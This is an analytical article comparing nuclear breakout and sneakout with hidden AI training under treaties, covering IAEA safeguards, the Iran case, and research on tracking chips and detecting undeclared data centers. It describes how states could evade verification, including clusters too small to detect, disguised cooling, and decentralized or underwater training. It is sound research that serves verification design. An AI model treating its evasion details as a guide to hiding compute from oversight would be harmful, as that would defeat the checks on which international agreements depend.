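# Nuclear breakout and sneakout as an analogy for hidden AI development

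## Breakout and sneakout in nuclear nonproliferation, 1991 to 2026

In nuclear nonproliferation, breakout means rushing to make a bomb at facilities that inspectors already watch, fast enough to finish before anyone can stop it. Sneakout means making one in secret, wholly or partly at facilities that the state has never reported. Both terms became common through the long dispute over Iran's nuclear program, but the problem is as old as the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970. All members except five recognized nuclear powers agree not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

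Writers on treaties to limit AI have borrowed the terms "breakout" and "sneakout" because a party to such a treaty could cheat in the same two ways. It could openly use its known data centers for a forbidden training run, or it could train the forbidden model on undeclared chips. These writers also ask whether the nuclear remedies would work for AI, since counting known machines does little to address hidden ones.

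A related term, creep-out, means a gradual advance in steps that are each too small to draw a response. Olli Heinonen, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, distinguishes it from sneakout in the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*, a fact sheet from shortly before the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. His example of creep-out is Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium gas. Under an interim agreement of November 2013, the stock should have stayed below 7.5 tons, but no IAEA report since then had shown it below that figure. Heinonen's definition of sneakout also includes mixed cases, in which a state could enrich uranium part of the way in a known plant and finish enriching it in a small secret one.

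Writers use these terms inconsistently, and some say creep-out when they mean sneakout. Simon Henderson (2021), in *Iranian Nuclear Breakout*, distinguishes a legal breakout, in which a state abandons its NPT commitments, from a technical one, in which it gets the capability before diplomacy or force can stop it. Jonathan Ruhe, in The Hill's *How Iran's nuclear breakout easily could become a 'sneakout'*, argued that with enough advanced centrifuges at known plants, Iran could make several bombs' worth of material before any inspector noticed. He called this a sneakout, but under the definitions above it is a very fast breakout.

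### How the secret programs came out

Safeguards, the IAEA's system of accounting, inspection and surveillance, began as a check on what states chose to report. A state listed its nuclear material and the plants that held it. Inspectors visited those plants, took measurements and samples, and put seals and cameras on what they had counted. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the agreements that followed the NPT covered all nuclear material in peaceful use anywhere in the country. But inspectors worked only from the state's own list, so they did not visit plants the state had left off it.

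Even a state that obeyed the original reporting rule could build most of an enrichment plant before telling the IAEA. The rule normally required a state to submit a new plant's design no later than 180 days before nuclear material arrived, according to a footnote in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a report on Iran. A later version, modified Code 3.1, required the state to report the plant when it decided to build it.

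Iraq showed how much weapons work could go on outside the list. Michael Eisenstadt notes in *Deterring an Iranian Nuclear Breakout* (Washington Institute, 2015) that before the 1991 Gulf War, nobody abroad knew the full extent of Iraq's weapons program or how advanced it was. IAEA inspectors uncovered it after the war, when the defeated government could not keep them out.

The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, which it has offered to states since 1997. A state that accepts the protocol reports on more of its nuclear activity and lets inspectors into places beyond its declared facilities. Under an ordinary safeguards agreement, the agency can check whether anyone has diverted declared material, but it needs the protocol to vouch for the absence of undeclared material. The IAEA says it can offer no "credible assurance" about undeclared material in Iran, which does not apply the protocol.

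Inspection itself exposed North Korea's false plutonium accounts, because the IAEA was already working at the right site, Yongbyon. Samples it took there in 1992, the year inspections began, contradicted what the government had reported about its reprocessing, the chemical separation of plutonium from spent fuel. North Korea hid its centrifuge plant at the same site more successfully. The United States had suspected an enrichment program for well over a decade, but learned of the plant only when the North Koreans showed it to visiting former American officials in 2010.

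Iran bought centrifuge technology in the 1980s and 1990s from the smuggling network of the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan. According to James Acton's *Who Cares about an Iranian Nuclear Breakout?* (2014), when an exiled opposition group made the program public in August 2002, Iran was running one secret facility in Tehran and building two more, including a large underground plant at Natanz. Four years later Iran resumed tunneling into a mountain near Qom for another enrichment plant, Fordow. It declared Fordow in September 2009, when Western intelligence agencies were about to reveal it. Eisenstadt judges that American intelligence learned of Natanz and Fordow late but not too late, several years after work had started and several years before the plants could operate.

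Libya was another of Khan's customers. The network ran for more than a decade before anyone began to break it up in 2001. Libya renounced its program at the end of 2003. North Korea was building a reactor in Syria that the United States discovered only in 2007, when it was nearly complete. Israel bombed it that year. The Syrians then scrubbed the site, but IAEA inspectors still found traces of processed uranium.

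The record is uneven, and Mauricio Baker's 2023 report on AI treaties later drew lessons from it. Apart from North Korea's plutonium work, these programs were exposed by spies, exiles, a war or the builders themselves, and inspectors arrived afterwards to confirm and measure. Eisenstadt thinks American intelligence has been very good at learning that a program exists and much worse at finding its key sites or judging its progress. The record also leaves out any program that nobody exposed. South Africa built half a dozen bombs while outside the NPT and announced them in 1993. Other governments had long suspected the program, but Washington had no confirmation until the announcement.

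### Breakout time and the one-year figure

Breakout time measures how quickly a state could make an open dash for a bomb. Iran's negotiating partners used the term to mean the time a state needs to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Weapons-grade uranium is more than 90 percent U-235, compared with 0.7 percent in natural uranium. The IAEA's "significant quantity", its yardstick for one bomb, comes to about 27 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium.

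Enrichment splits a feed of uranium into a richer product and a poorer waste, the tails. Engineers measure the effort in separative work units (SWU):

SWU = P·V(p) + T·V(t) − F·V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) · ln(x / (1 − x))

P, T and F are the kilograms of product, tails and feed, and p, t and f are the fractions of U-235 in each. Because U-235 is conserved, producing one kilogram of 90 percent uranium from natural feed (0.711 percent), with tails of 0.3 percent, requires about 218.2 kilograms of feed and leaves 217.2 kilograms of tails. The work is then 1.8 + 1,253.8 − 1,062.6, or about 193 SWU. A significant quantity therefore takes about 5,200 SWU, close to the round 5,000 in Heinonen's fact sheet.

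Most of that work is done at low enrichment levels, so a state's stockpile can matter more than its centrifuges. Starting from uranium enriched to 3.5 percent, the level of ordinary reactor fuel, the same formula gives about 71 SWU per kilogram. Starting from 60 percent material, the figure is under 6, according to calculations published in 2025 by Iran Watch, a research project on Iran's weapons programs.

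The main limits in the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), Iran's 2015 deal with the United States, China, France, Germany, Russia and the United Kingdom, were therefore on centrifuges and enriched uranium. According to the Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations*, Iran could have 6,104 installed centrifuges of the old IR-1 type, of which 5,060 could enrich uranium for the first ten years, and could stockpile no more than 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium gas for fifteen years. The association, which supported the deal, estimated that these limits put Iran more than a year from having enough material for a bomb.

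The one-year estimate can be checked with simple arithmetic. Three hundred kilograms of the gas contain about 203 kilograms of uranium, enough to make some 7 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium with about 500 SWU. The other 20 kilograms would have to come from natural uranium at 193 SWU per kilogram, which adds about 3,800 SWU and brings the total to about 4,300. An IR-1 has averaged about 0.8 SWU a year at Natanz, so 5,060 of them would deliver roughly 4,050 SWU a year and take a little under 13 months. If each machine delivered 1 SWU a year, as Heinonen assumed in his estimates, it would take ten months. One year was a fair round number, but it depended on the poor performance of Iran's centrifuges.

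The figure also covered only the production of uranium gas. To make a usable weapon, a state would still have to turn the gas into metal, shape the metal into a core, build an explosive package and have a way to deliver it. The association estimated that these steps would take several months or longer. Hardly any government would abandon the NPT for a single untested weapon.

Heinonen explains the one-year target by the rule that breakout time has to cover both the time to detect a violation and the time to act on it. If Iran did not try to hide its work at a known plant, he expected the IAEA to notice within two weeks at worst, and its board to take formal action within another week or two. If Iran did try to hide it, laboratory results from environmental samples would take at least two months, and a second round would take another month. He estimated that this would leave other governments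 only three or four months to respond. Researchers have since tried to estimate a breakout time for AI.

### Acton's argument and the 2015 deal

In late 2014 the talks with Iran were stuck on how many of its roughly 19,000 centrifuges it could keep. Acton, a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thought the talks were focused on the wrong issue. The IAEA had found six states in violation of their nonproliferation commitments: Iran, Iraq, North Korea, Libya, Romania and Syria. All six had hidden activities that they were legally obliged to report, and none had brazenly tried to divert declared material that inspectors were monitoring. Acton considered this entirely rational, because the agency is so good at monitoring what states declare that a state has a better chance of cheating with activities it keeps secret. He wanted the United States to let Iran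 keep more centrifuges in return for more transparency, including interviews with Iranian scientists without minders present and the right to take environmental samples in any publicly accessible place.

I find no serious dispute that sneakout was more likely than breakout. American intelligence agencies also expected Iran to use secret sites if it tried to build a bomb.

States may have avoided breakout because inspectors were watching their declared material and limits made a dash slow, in which case the limits worked. Eisenstadt also points out that Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea all made weapons-usable material at known sites. Unless Iran built an entire secret fuel cycle, he argues, a hidden plant would have to take its raw material from the declared program, so tight control of declared stocks also hinders sneakout.

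The final deal had measures against both breakout and sneakout, and Acton (2015), in *Iran Ain't Gonna Sneak Out Under This Deal*, judged those against sneakout impressive. Iran had to apply the Additional Protocol. Inspectors would also track centrifuge components and uranium, starting at the mills with yellowcake, the concentrate that is later made into feed for enrichment. A secret plant would then need secret supplies of ore and centrifuges, and each purchase or workshop would be another chance to get caught. A Procurement Working Group would oversee all imports with a nuclear use. Any such item found in Iran that had bypassed this channel would itself be evidence of cheating, whatever its intended use.

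Access to suspect sites drew the most criticism. Inspectors could ask to go anywhere, including military sites, if they had evidence of undeclared nuclear activity, but Iran could contest a request for up to 24 days before it fell into non-compliance. Opponents wanted "anytime, anywhere" inspections. Acton replied that uranium leaves lasting traces. The IAEA found them at the Kalaye Electric Factory, Iran's secret site in Tehran, and at Syria's bombed reactor, even though both countries had tried to sanitize the sites. This argument is strong for any building where uranium has been, but weaker for a workshop that only assembles centrifuges or a laboratory that only tests bomb components.

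The headline overstated Acton's argument. He wrote that small centrifuge plants are hard to find and that nothing guaranteed success, but he argued that sneakout would be much more likely without a deal than with one.

### Iran since the strikes of June 2025

The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed its limits the following year. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and shut inspectors out of its centrifuge workshops. By the spring of 2025, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran’s Nuclear Program After the Strikes*, Iran could have made enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb within days and for as many as ten within weeks. Inspectors still visited the enrichment plants regularly and would have noticed an attempt to do so. Iran stayed in that position for more than a year without trying to break out, much as Acton would have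 predicted.

On 12 June 2025 Iran declared a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. The IAEA planned to inspect it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that day. The United States joined the bombing on 22 June, and the IAEA withdrew its inspectors. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating.

The attack also ended the IAEA's accounting of Iran's enriched uranium. The agency estimates that Iran held 9,874.9 kilograms just before the attack, including 440.9 kilograms enriched up to 60 percent. In June 2026 it told its board that it could provide no information on the stockpile's current size, composition or whereabouts. It also could not say how many centrifuges Iran has, which it has been unable to track since Iran closed its centrifuge workshops to inspectors in 2021.

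A second American and Israeli war on Iran began in February 2026 and led to a truce, then to an interim memorandum in June. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, signaled that inspectors would visit the enrichment sites, but Tehran said they could come only after a final deal, according to AP's *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites* (2026). Inspectors have still not visited those sites. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the only inspections in the quarter before the board's November meeting took place at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. The agency does not know exactly where the enrichment plant at Isfahan is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to the confidential report described in Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Although Iran has declared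 the plant, the agency is little better able to detect a breakout there than at an undeclared facility.

A breakout estimate depends on the uranium feed, the centrifuges and whether a working plant exists, and all three are now guesses. Iran Watch estimated how long a secret site would take to enrich enough uranium for five bombs, at 20 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium each. The shortest estimate is 15 days, with 3,132 centrifuges and Iran's stock of 60 percent enriched uranium. The longest is 1,535 days, more than four years, with 1,044 centrifuges and only natural uranium. Neither includes the time to build the site. If Iran's production of advanced centrifuges since February 2021 exceeded the number it installed at its known plants by a tenth, it would have about 1,300 to spare, enough for the smaller site. A thousand of them fit in the space of two and a half basketball courts.

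American intelligence agencies estimate that Iran would need nine months to a year to finish a weapon, up from three to six months before the June 2025 strikes, and the 2026 war did not change their estimate, according to Arab News' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran’s nuclear program, sources say* (2026). This estimate covers the time to build a usable bomb, so it is not comparable to the nuclear deal's one-year figure, which covered only the time to produce the uranium for one. The Arms Control Association's worst-case estimate for the uranium alone was a matter of weeks, assuming Iran had already installed advanced centrifuges at a hidden site and delivered uranium enriched to 60 percent there.

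Detection now relies mostly on intelligence. That intelligence may be good, since the 2025 strikes showed how deeply Israel had penetrated the Iranian program. Iran Watch considers this penetration a serious risk for anyone in Tehran thinking of building a secret plant. Commercial satellite images available to the IAEA showed regular vehicle traffic in early 2026 at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium. The agency asked to go in and check the inventory, but Iran did not allow it.

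## Mauricio Baker's 2023 report on nuclear verification and AI treaties

The nuclear record can guide writers on AI treaties only if verifying an AI treaty is similar to verifying a nuclear one. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) examined this comparison in detail, asking whether states could check compliance with an AI treaty and what they would have to prepare first. He did most of the research as an independent contractor with OpenAI's policy research team, though his views are not necessarily the company's.

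Baker conducted a case study of three kinds of treaty: those against the spread of nuclear weapons, those limiting American and Soviet (later Russian) weapons, and bans on nuclear tests. For each, he described how verification works, which known violations it caught or missed, and what governments objected to in the negotiations. For AI, he considered only training that needs very large numbers of specialized chips, because algorithms and data are harder to track. He discusses sneakout as the problem of undeclared facilities, which inspectors have to tackle separately from checking declared ones, though he never uses the words "sneakout" or "breakout".

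### The record and its limits

Baker found that the strongest widely used system for each kind of treaty has had no known major failure. For nonproliferation, that system is safeguards with the Additional Protocol. For arms limits, it is the mix of data exchanges, inspections and satellites under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, START I and New START. For test bans, it is a network of about 300 sensor stations, which detected all six of North Korea's known tests. The older safeguards, which lacked the protocol, missed secret facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria, although none of these programs produced a bomb.

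Negotiators had not designed the older safeguards to find such sites. Experts have suggested several reasons, mostly without much evidence: negotiators trusted intelligence agencies to spot secret plants, doubted that most states could build a whole fuel cycle alone, and thought governments would never accept inspectors with such wide access.

Intelligence agencies have been essential to finding undeclared nuclear facilities. The IAEA has investigated such facilities in four countries. In Syria, North Korea and Iran it acted mainly or entirely on intelligence tips, and in Iraq it had special powers from the UN Security Council after the Gulf War. An exile group made Iran's Natanz facility public, but Baker cites analysts who think American intelligence had already told the IAEA about it. He suggests that inspectors still matter because other governments may not believe an accusation that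 comes only from one country's spies.

Governments created the Additional Protocol to close this gap, but Baker calls it "nearly untested" against secret weapons work. He knew of no state that had tried to build or run a secret fuel-cycle plant while applying it. The closest case was Iran, where inspectors used the protocol to take samples at three suspected sites and found uranium particles that Iran struggled to explain. Other governments had pointed out at least some of those sites. The IAEA is also slow to clear states of suspicion. For 2021, it was still evaluating whether 60 of the 132 states with the protocol in force had undeclared nuclear material or activities.

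A clean record with so few attempts is weak evidence that the system would catch a determined cheat. A system that caught only half of all serious violations would still have a one-in-four chance of catching both of two violations. A state that wants a secret plant can also decline to adopt the protocol. There may have been few attempts because verification deters cheating, or because few of the states concerned wanted to cheat. The one serious allegation of secret cheating under the INF Treaty, START I and New START concerned a banned Russian missile. The United States did not accuse Russia until about five years after development began, though this was apparently some two years before Russia finished testing the missile.

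Baker gives two reasons to think that few secret bomb programs remain unknown. States that build bombs usually want others to know, for deterrence and prestige, and new leaders often reveal old secrets. The first reason is weaker for AI, because a developer could benefit from a forbidden model without revealing it, for example by using it to speed up its own research.

### The case for "qualified optimism"

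Baker concludes that the nuclear record supports "qualified optimism" about AI treaties. He starts from one possible design, in which large-scale training takes place on chips with built-in verification features, such as a tamper-evident log of each chip's activity. He then reviews the objections governments raised in nuclear negotiations and identifies the three most likely to cause trouble again: secrecy, cost, and the lack of legal authority and precedent. He argues that the right preparations would make each "manageable", meaning that some nuclear verification system faced a similar or greater difficulty, yet governments adopted it and it worked.

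Nearly all states report where their nuclear energy facilities are, and the United States and Russia told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. Inspectors can also check weapons without seeing secret details, as they did under New START when they counted the warheads on a missile through soft covers that hid the design. AI companies would want similar protection for their models and data, so the first preparation Baker recommends is developing private, secure and affordable ways to check chips.

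To judge the cost, he estimated how many chips inspectors would have to examine at random each year:

number examined = F · log(1 − p) / log(1 − M/N)

N is the number of chips in the pool, M is the number that a serious violation would need, p is the desired chance of picking at least one chip involved in the violation, and F is the number of rounds of inspection per year. Baker assumed a pool of 2.5 billion chips, far more than existed, and a violation that needed 10,000 to 100,000 of them for a year. For a 90 percent chance of detection, inspectors would have to examine about 580,000 chips if the violation needed 10,000, and about 58,000 if it needed 100,000. By his rough count, the IAEA already checks some 165,000 seals and other items a year, so the burden would not be wildly different. The number of checks depends on the ratio of M to N. If a violation needed 1 percent of all chips,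 about 230 checks would be enough.

The formula covers only chips on the inspectors' list. Sampling can reveal that listed chips have gone missing, but it cannot pick chips that were never listed, so detecting sneakout also requires other checks.

Because of the legal barrier, the second preparation is an initial verification system that is incomplete but easy to extend. IAEA safeguards first covered only research reactors, then all declared facilities in a country, and from the 1990s undeclared ones too. After the discoveries in Iraq, the agency found that its existing agreements allowed environmental sampling, and it began sampling. The new powers in the Additional Protocol needed each state's ratification and took years longer.

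These precedents show that governments have overcome each difficulty in at least one case, but not that they could overcome all three together. Most of the unsolved technical work is in the first preparation. Baker calls the preparations "tall orders". He also thought states would be less willing to accept costly verification for AI than for nuclear weapons, at least while AI security remained a low priority.

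### Accounting for the chips

An appendix describes how inspectors could track cutting-edge AI chips. Baker offers the scheme to show that familiar nuclear methods could work for this purpose, not as a policy recommendation. Each chip would have a unique identifier, and states would report the locations of all these chips and the machines that make them. States could keep data-center-quality chips only in factories, data centers, storage sites and disposal sites, or briefly in transit.

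The first checks are meant to detect secret chip production. At known chip factories, instruments on the machines would record output, and inspectors would compare it with purchases of materials. Monitors at the gates would check what leaves, as American and Soviet monitors once did at each other's missile plants. To find an unreported factory, verifiers would use satellites, the sales records of firms that supply chipmakers, and challenge inspections of suspect locations.

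To guard against diversion, inspectors would pick identifiers at random and ask to see the matching chips. Cameras would cover storage sites and shipments. Owners would have to either destroy old chips in front of inspectors or store them until they were obsolete.

If chips reached an undeclared site anyway, verifiers would look for it by using satellites and tracking purchases of data-center equipment, then ask to inspect it. They would also search declared data centers for unlisted chips and hidden rooms.

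Baker counts at least five layers of defense: two or more against each way of getting chips to a secret site, two or more against using them there, and human sources such as informants. He thinks the factory checks, random sampling and storage rule together could catch at least 90 percent of attempts to get chips to secret sites. Some layers are better proven than others. Checks on factories and listed chips resemble the IAEA's accounting of declared material, which has a long and good record. The search for undeclared data centers resembles the search for undeclared nuclear plants, where the older safeguards failed and detection depended mostly on spies. The scheme therefore has its best chance of stopping sneakout before the chips reach a secret site.

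### Differences between chips and uranium

Baker lists several differences between AI and nuclear verification. He sees no obvious counterpart in AI to the uranium traces that inspectors can sample, so Acton's reply to critics of the Iran deal's 24-day limit does not apply to AI. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that inspectors can detect nuclear material at borders by its radiation, but chips emit none.

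Verifiers may also have to find out how hardware is used. The same chips can train a permitted model or a forbidden one, so inspectors might need limited access to code, chips or models. Nuclear treaties offer no precedent for this. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), nuclear inspectors can measure physical things against objective standards, but AI has no comparable method for detecting harmful outcomes in advance. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that an inspector can count centrifuges without being as capable as the party under inspection, but cannot verify an AI system's capabilities that way. Both objections apply mainly to declared data centers. To expose sneakout, inspectors might only have to find a large cluster that should have been declared, and they can count chips much as they count centrifuges.

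Inspectors would have fewer places to watch for AI than for nuclear weapons, because production of high-end chips is highly concentrated, while uranium sources and nuclear facilities are more spread out. The last difference is political will. Governments negotiated nuclear verification after clear demonstrations of what the weapons could do, whereas in 2023 Baker considered some AI risks more speculative.

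### The "Six Layers" report of 2025

Baker returned to the subject in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), which divides verification into four tasks. Verifiers must check that developers describe their declared uses of chips truthfully, that those uses follow the rules, that declared data centers have no unreported uses, and that nobody has a hidden cluster. A cheat will choose the method with the lowest chance of detection, so a regime is roughly as strong as its weakest task, which is also how Acton reasoned about Iran.

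The six layers in the report's subtitle are security features inside chips, taps on the data passing between chips, sensors that measure quantities such as power use, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Any one of these layers could in principle cover all four tasks if states fully developed it.

The report proposes two main technical measures against hidden clusters. Verifiers could follow random samples of chips from the factory to their destruction, or manufacturers could build tamper-proof chips and servers that refuse to run forbidden work. Chips already in use are a problem for both. Baker and colleagues think verifiers could perhaps trace many of them retroactively. Replacing them would be expensive, since four million Nvidia H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

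In 2023, Baker counted satellites and inspections of suspect sites among his layers of defense. In later work, Baker and colleagues treat them only as supplements, because well-hidden data centers would be hard to find this way, as would decentralized training, which spreads one training run over many smaller clusters. Chip tracking and whistleblower programs could still work against decentralized training. But if a developer could train a forbidden model on thousands of consumer devices, methods that focus on AI chips would fail, and verifiers would have to rely on whistleblowers among the many accomplices.

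Nobody knows how reliable that would be. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors and Google's on Gemini lists 1,254, but a violator could use a small, closely vetted team, and automation could make it even smaller. Baker and colleagues conclude that the layers based on people could give some assurance with little preparation, but that violators could probably get around the technical layers until research advances substantially. Unlike the uranium needed for a bomb, the resources needed to train a given AI system keep shrinking as chips and algorithms improve, so Baker and colleagues also doubt that any regime could enforce a fixed compute threshold indefinitely.

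### Studies of IAEA tools and treaty data in 2026

Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looked for AI counterparts to 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states. A public database of news, research and other open sources gets a high feasibility rating because researchers could build it without anyone's consent. Voluntary reporting by developers gets a medium rating. Mandatory lists of data-center hardware, which Baker's chip accounting depends on, get a low rating because they require a central body with the power to demand them. The ratings measure how easy each tool would be to introduce, not how well it would expose a hidden cluster.

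Two teams at an April 2026 workshop used a database of arms control agreements from Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre. In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on how intensive their verification was. START I scored highest, at 58.7, followed by New START, the INF Treaty and the Iran deal. Agreements on high-risk weapons scored only about 14 points more on average than those on low-risk ones, and the Biological Weapons Convention scored 18.8. The team thinks political conditions explain such outliers better than the danger of the weapons does. The American–Soviet treaties scored well because both sides had equal reason and ability to demand strict checks. The scores depend on weights the team chose, and they do not measure how well verification catches cheating. Even so, they are a reason to doubt that greater danger from AI would by itself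 bring stronger verification.

Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, studied 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties. All ten clauses that protect satellites and other national means of monitoring from interference were in bilateral treaties. A multilateral AI treaty would need a new way to protect the monitoring that the search for hidden data centers depends on. They also warn that states tend not to request formal challenge inspections when a great power backs the suspect. They propose automatic triggers, so that anomalies in data on power grids, chip exports or cloud computing would start an inspection without any government having to make an accusation. That would remove a political obstacle, but it would work only if the hidden cluster left a trace in the data.

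## Searching for undeclared AI chips and data centers, 2024 to 2026

A secret training run leaves different traces depending on where the state gets its chips. The state could leave a whole data center off its declaration, as Iran did with the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow. It could divert chips between the factory and their declared destination, much as the Khan network smuggled centrifuge technology. Or it could train the forbidden model in a data center that inspectors already visit and lie about what the chips were doing, much as North Korea gave false accounts of its plutonium at Yongbyon. Only the first two methods count as sneakout in the strict sense, because the third needs no secret site.

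Disguised runs are probably the easiest to police, because inspectors at least know where the chips are. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a method much like the IAEA's accounting for uranium. A data center would keep a register of what its chips had done, and inspectors would rerun some of the listed jobs on computers that both sides trusted. The operator would then have to show that the unexplained chip-hours were too few for a forbidden run. Such computers would be hard to build, but Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that inspectors who remain unsure could insist on a complete shutdown. This crude fallback would not help with a data center that nobody has found. Even so, when Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed eight proposals for AI agreements, they found more attention to monitoring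 known data centers than to diversion or hidden sites.

### Looking for buildings or following chips

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) gives an early list of ten ways to verify compliance. A government can use five without the suspected country's consent: satellite and infrared imaging, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs records and financial intelligence. Three are inspections of data centers, chip factories and AI developers, which do require that consent. The other two are features that manufacturers would build into chips to report their location or signal a forbidden use.

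Some of the methods are already used in nuclear verification. The IAEA, for example, uses satellite images to check what states report. Wasil and colleagues found a possible way around every method they list, so they recommend combining several.

Verifiers can use these methods to look for suspicious buildings or to follow chips from the factories that make them, as in Baker's chip-accounting scheme. Following chips should reveal a secret cluster as a gap in the records. Scher and Thiergart would do both, but they expect more from following chips. They think a state could probably hide a data center of 5,000 chips, and with distributed training, several of these could do the work of a large one. Each would need about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and about 500 data centers worldwide already had more than 10 megawatts of capacity.

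Their second reason is that an agreement would regulate the chips themselves. When they wrote, more than 80 percent of data-center power went to non-AI work, so searching for data centers would lead inspectors to many buildings without AI chips, including some that run governments' classified networks. They also note that fewer than 20 factories are needed to produce the world's AI chips.

According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that goes with them, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Baker had already counted this narrow supply chain as an advantage over uranium. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a secret factory for frontier chips infeasible today because it would be too large and complex. If simpler chips became good enough for a violation, a secret factory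 would become more plausible, but it would still be easier to find than the data centers it supplied.

The advantage disappears once chips leave the factory, because they don't shed traces that inspectors can swab for, as uranium does. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) considers new chips much easier to track than those already sold. Smuggled chips may have no formal records, governments that expect a ban may stockpile them, and some may refuse to open military data centers. He adds that a small share of the world's chips could be enough to undermine an agreement, because a forbidden training run needs a certain number of chips, regardless of how many others inspectors monitor. The IAEA has a similar problem with Iran's uncounted centrifuges.

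### How large a data center must be before it shows

Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from the research group Epoch AI to estimate how much is already known about who owns the world's frontier AI chips and where they are. Epoch traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips, or 78 percent, to the company that owned them. It attributed 1.12 million of the rest to China and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. It had located the buildings for only about 3 million chips, or 15 percent of the total, but it had looked just for large sites.

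Epoch expects that further work could trace much of the remainder, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for, and treats this as an approximate upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. A hidden cluster could exceed that limit, because a chip with a known owner can still be in an unknown building, and a government could use chips that belong to its own companies. On the other hand, Epoch works from public sources, whereas a treaty body might be able to demand sales records.

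Epoch AI estimates a data center's power partly from its cooling equipment, because nearly all the electricity chips use becomes heat. Its *Google Omaha*, updated in September 2026, combines this method with satellite images, regulatory filings and data on chips. It puts Google's data center in Omaha at 237 megawatts and the equivalent of 199,000 Nvidia H100 chips. 404 Media's *researchers are hunting america for hidden datacenters* quotes Epoch's warning that some data centers will be too obscure to discover, and that the many sites under 100 megawatts could add up to a lot of computing power.

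How much the cooling gives away depends on the size of the site, as Koopmanschap and Barten show for three sizes:

| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling | Where else it is common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | about 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Much larger buildings |
| 1,000 | about 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | about 0.1 MW | Small air-conditioning units | 43 percent of US commercial buildings |

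A data center for 10,000 H100-equivalents needs only about 2,000 square meters, a little under twice the space that Iran Watch allowed for a thousand centrifuges. A row of cooling towers beside a building that small stands out, because in the United States only 3 percent of commercial buildings under 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones. But cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 megawatts. A 1-megawatt site can use the same chillers as a supermarket, and a 100-kilowatt site fits in a 12-meter container.

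Electricity records also become less useful as sites get smaller. Data centers draw a steady load day and night, unlike most commercial buildings. Verifiers looking for a secret 10-megawatt site would have to distinguish it from several hundred to more than a thousand other data centers, as well as smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. A 0.1-megawatt site would look like any of millions of American businesses.

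Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites above about 10 megawatts are mostly detectable and that detection drops sharply below that. They base this figure on one piece of open research, Joshua Clymer's program for recognizing data centers in satellite images. The program recognized every site above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all the smaller ones. There were only four of these, at 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts, so the true limit could be anywhere between 3.2 and 10. Koopmanschap and Barten do not report how many larger sites Clymer tested. They acknowledge that more effort might reveal smaller sites and that intelligence agencies may have better methods.

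Better chips will also let a cheater fit more computing power under any limit set in megawatts. Epoch projects that the Omaha site will reach 904,000 H100-equivalents in 2028 on 395 megawatts. At that efficiency, 10 megawatts would run about 23,000 H100-equivalents, more than twice the number in the table.

All these limits apply to sites that nobody is trying to hide. If a state is trying to hide one, Koopmanschap and Barten do not think verifiers could rule out a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal. This range is a judgment, and they stress that it is very uncertain. Utility records do not cover a site that generates its own electricity, and most of the data traffic in a training run never leaves the building. Seismic and acoustic sensors could help confirm a suspicion, even about an underground site, but only if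 they are already in place nearby.

### Underwater data centers

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, September 2026) examined whether a state could train a frontier model using 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed. Small underwater data centers already exist. A Chinese company runs commercial ones off Hainan, and Microsoft kept 864 servers in a sealed capsule off Orkney from 2018 to 2020. Fewer than 1 percent of Microsoft's servers failed, about an eighth of the usual rate on land.

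Teague and his co-authors think power and cooling would be manageable at the larger scale, but maintenance would be a severe problem. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Common repairs include reseating a connector or cleaning dust from a fiber cable, which nobody can do inside a sealed capsule. A state could install a lot of spare equipment instead, but that would be expensive and time-consuming.

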